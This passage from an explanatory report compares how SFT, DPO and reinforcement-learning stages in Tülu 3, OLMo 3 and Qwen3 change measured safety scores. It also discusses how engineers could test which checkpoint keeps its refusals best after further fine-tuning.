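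The different SFT data or the reasoning version's GRPO could explain the gap, and the scoring may have contributed too. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful, but Mistral removed the reasoning before its reward model scored answers for online DPO. Online DPO could therefore have taught the model to give safe answers without discouraging harmful reasoning.

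Results from Qwen3-8B suggest that such an effect can reach almost 7 percentage points without any difference in training. Users can switch this model's reasoning on and off, and the weights are the same in both modes. On prompts without added attack text, Li and colleagues rated 8.8 per cent of its responses unsafe with reasoning off. With reasoning on, they rated 11.5 per cent of the final answers unsafe, and 15.6 per cent of responses when they also counted harmful reasoning.

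Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran a similar test on four sizes of Qwen3 and examined only the final answers. Reasoning increased the share of unsafe answers at every size, by 1.7 percentage points at 8B and 9.1 at 1.7B. Anyone who fine-tunes an instruct and a reasoning model to compare their durability should therefore score the answers separately from the reasoning and, where possible, test both models in the same mode.

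### Tülu 3: three stages on Llama 3.1

The Allen Institute for AI published every post-training stage of Tülu 3, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Lambert and colleagues list the prompts used in each stage, so outsiders can count the safety data.

SFT used 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (12 per cent) came from three datasets about safety and declining requests. Those datasets also include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to limit over-refusal. The second stage, DPO, used 354,192 preference pairs in the main mix, well below the roughly one million in Lambert's later summary. To build the pairs, another model compared answers from the SFT model with answers from other models. About 64,000 of the prompts available for DPO (15 per cent) came from the safety datasets, although no single model used all the available prompts.

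The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its prompts covered mathematics and precise instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. None of the datasets listed for this stage concerned safety.

Tülu 3's DPO also differs from the standard version because it takes the length of each answer into account. In the earlier notation, where $h_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio of an answer's probability to its probability under the reference model, the usual form of this margin is

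$$m = \beta\left[\frac{h_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{h_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right].$$

Suppose the better answer is a 40-token refusal and the worse one is a 400-token harmful answer. Under standard DPO, lowering the log-probability of every token in the harmful answer by 0.01 widens the margin ten times as much as raising that of every token in the refusal by 0.01. With the correction for length, the two changes count equally. Compared with Meta's DPO, Tülu 3's may therefore have put more weight on making refusals likely and less on making harmful answers unlikely. That difference could matter for durability, but the label "DPO" doesn't show it.

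The table gives the average safety score after each stage, with Meta's own post-training of the same base for comparison. Higher is safer.

| Size | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Meta's Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 86.8 |

At all three sizes the SFT model was the safest, and DPO lowered the safety score by 2 to 6 points. DPO improved many other abilities; at 8B, for example, the share of answers that a judge preferred on a chat benchmark rose from 12 to 34 per cent. A developer that cared about overall quality would accept that trade-off. If the institute had not published the other models, the engineers would see only the final one.

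Tülu 3's last stage changed safety by at most 1.7 points, down at two sizes and up at one. The stage contained no safety prompts, so it was in effect further training on harmless data, and the small change is mildly encouraging for the bank. But the stage used reinforcement learning, which usually penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point. The bank would probably use SFT, which has no such penalty.

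### OLMo 3: several branches from one base

The institute's OLMo models, unlike Tülu 3, are fully open. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes post-training for OLMo 2 that follows Tülu 3's three stages, with changes to the SFT data. For two model sizes, the team removed some synthetic examples that mentioned a date cutoff, partly because those examples seemed to make the model begin its answers with "As an AI language model". Refusals often begin with that phrase too. Meta made a similar change when it cut back on apologies in Llama 3's data, but with OLMo 2 outsiders can compare the datasets and test whether the change affected refusals.

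*Olmo 3* (2025) describes three lines of post-training from the same base model. The Instruct and Think lines each went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The third line, RL-Zero, went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Latif and colleagues tested twelve checkpoints of the 7B model on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The table shows the percentage of final answers that a judge model rated unsafe.

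| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Most of the improvement came with SFT, as in Tülu 3. DPO then made both lines less safe. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss on SORRY-Bench, but the Instruct model after SFT was still the safest of all. The difference between 3.0 and 3.9 per cent could be chance, since the team sampled only one response per prompt, but chance is a less likely explanation for the doubling on AILuminate.

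Both the Instruct and Think lines use SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but after SFT the Think model gave almost three times as many unsafe answers as the Instruct model. The two lines had different data and aims, so Latif and colleagues do not attribute the gap to reasoning alone.

The five RL-Zero models are the clearest evidence against explaining a model's safety by its training method. They share a base model and a general method, and none had SFT, but the institute trained them on different tasks. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained to follow precise instructions gave unsafe answers 10.3 per cent of the time, the mixed version 20.2 per cent, the coding version 25.7 per cent, the mathematics version 35.1 per cent and the version for general tasks 55.7 per cent. Reinforcement learning made the base model much safer or much less safe, depending on the tasks. Some of the low figures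 may reflect poor answers rather than refusals, because the judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave substantive help.

### What stage checkpoints can and cannot separate

It is tempting to read the Tülu 3 scores as evidence that DPO harms safety. The same thing happened in OLMo 3, and in Cohere's experiment with Aya when DPO followed SFT. Yet DPO on its own made Aya safer. Let $Y(\theta)$ be a model's safety score. The difference between two neighbouring checkpoints is

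$$\Delta_{\text{DPO}} = Y(\theta_{\text{DPO}}) - Y(\theta_{\text{SFT}}),$$

and it measures what happened when the institute added this DPO stage, with this data and these settings, after this SFT stage. A different SFT stage could have changed the result.

The order of the methods can greatly affect how effective each one appears. Suppose a base model scores 40, SFT or DPO alone raises the score to 80, and using both raises it to 85 in either order. If the developer runs SFT first, the score rises 40 points after SFT and another 5 after DPO. Running DPO first would swap these gains. In either case, the published checkpoints would make the first method look eight times as effective as the second, even though the two are equally effective in this example.

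The stages also depend on each other's data. The SFT model wrote many of the answers in Tülu 3's preference pairs, so changing SFT would have changed the DPO data. SFT alone could also have produced a better model than the SFT checkpoint. Lambert and colleagues found that performance was still improving as they added SFT data, but they stopped because they had reserved other prompts for DPO. A laboratory that planned to use only SFT would have used those prompts differently.

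Scores also vary by chance. When the team repeated SFT on the 70B model with three random seeds, the average score across all skills ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, and the team kept the best run. The drop of 5.4 safety points after DPO is about twice that 2.6-point spread, though the safety score alone may vary more between runs than the average does.

### Fine-tuning the published checkpoints

The scores for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 describe the checkpoints as released, but the engineers want to know how each would behave after the bank's fine-tuning. They could test this directly by fine-tuning the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of Tülu 3 8B on the same customer-service dialogues, with the same method and several random seeds, and measuring refusals and general ability before and after.

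A stage that lowers safety at release might still make it more durable. Suppose, using invented final scores, that fine-tuning lowered the SFT model's safety score from 93 to 60 and the DPO model's from 87 to 75. The SFT model would have the higher published score, but the bank would be better off with the DPO model. Adding Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to the test would show how a different recipe on the same base compares, but wouldn't explain any difference.

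Fine-tuning four Tülu 3 versions with three seeds each takes twelve runs, and the engineers don't have to do any safety training themselves. If the DPO model proved more durable, they could use the public data to investigate why. They could give the published SFT checkpoint more SFT on the preferred answers from the DPO data, to check whether the extra examples alone explain the result. They could also repeat DPO without the safety pairs, to see whether preference training on other subjects protects refusals.

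Both of those runs start from a published checkpoint. Reversing the order would take more compute, because the engineers would have to run DPO on the base model and then repeat SFT, which took the institute six hours on 32 high-end chips for the 8B model. The reversed version would also differ in more than order, because the preference pairs contain answers from an SFT model that would not yet exist.

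A result from Tülu 3 alone might depend on a peculiarity of its data, but other developers have released suitable checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists SFT and DPO versions of Zephyr, which another team built on Mistral 7B, and of OLMo 2 at four sizes from 1B to 32B. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds Apertus 1.5, a fully open model with an unusual order of stages: SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Because reinforcement learning comes between SFT and DPO in Apertus, a fair test of DPO compares its checkpoint with the one after reinforcement learning.

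*Coopshift* (2026), which uses checkpoints from seven model lines to study cooperation, cautions that the same stage name covers different data and objectives in each. These lines are therefore not repetitions of one experiment. If the DPO checkpoint outlasted its predecessor in nearly all of them, the engineers would have good reason to expect some benefit from adding DPO to their own model. If it did so in only half, the data and the earlier stages would probably matter more than the method, and the engineers would need the control runs to find out which.
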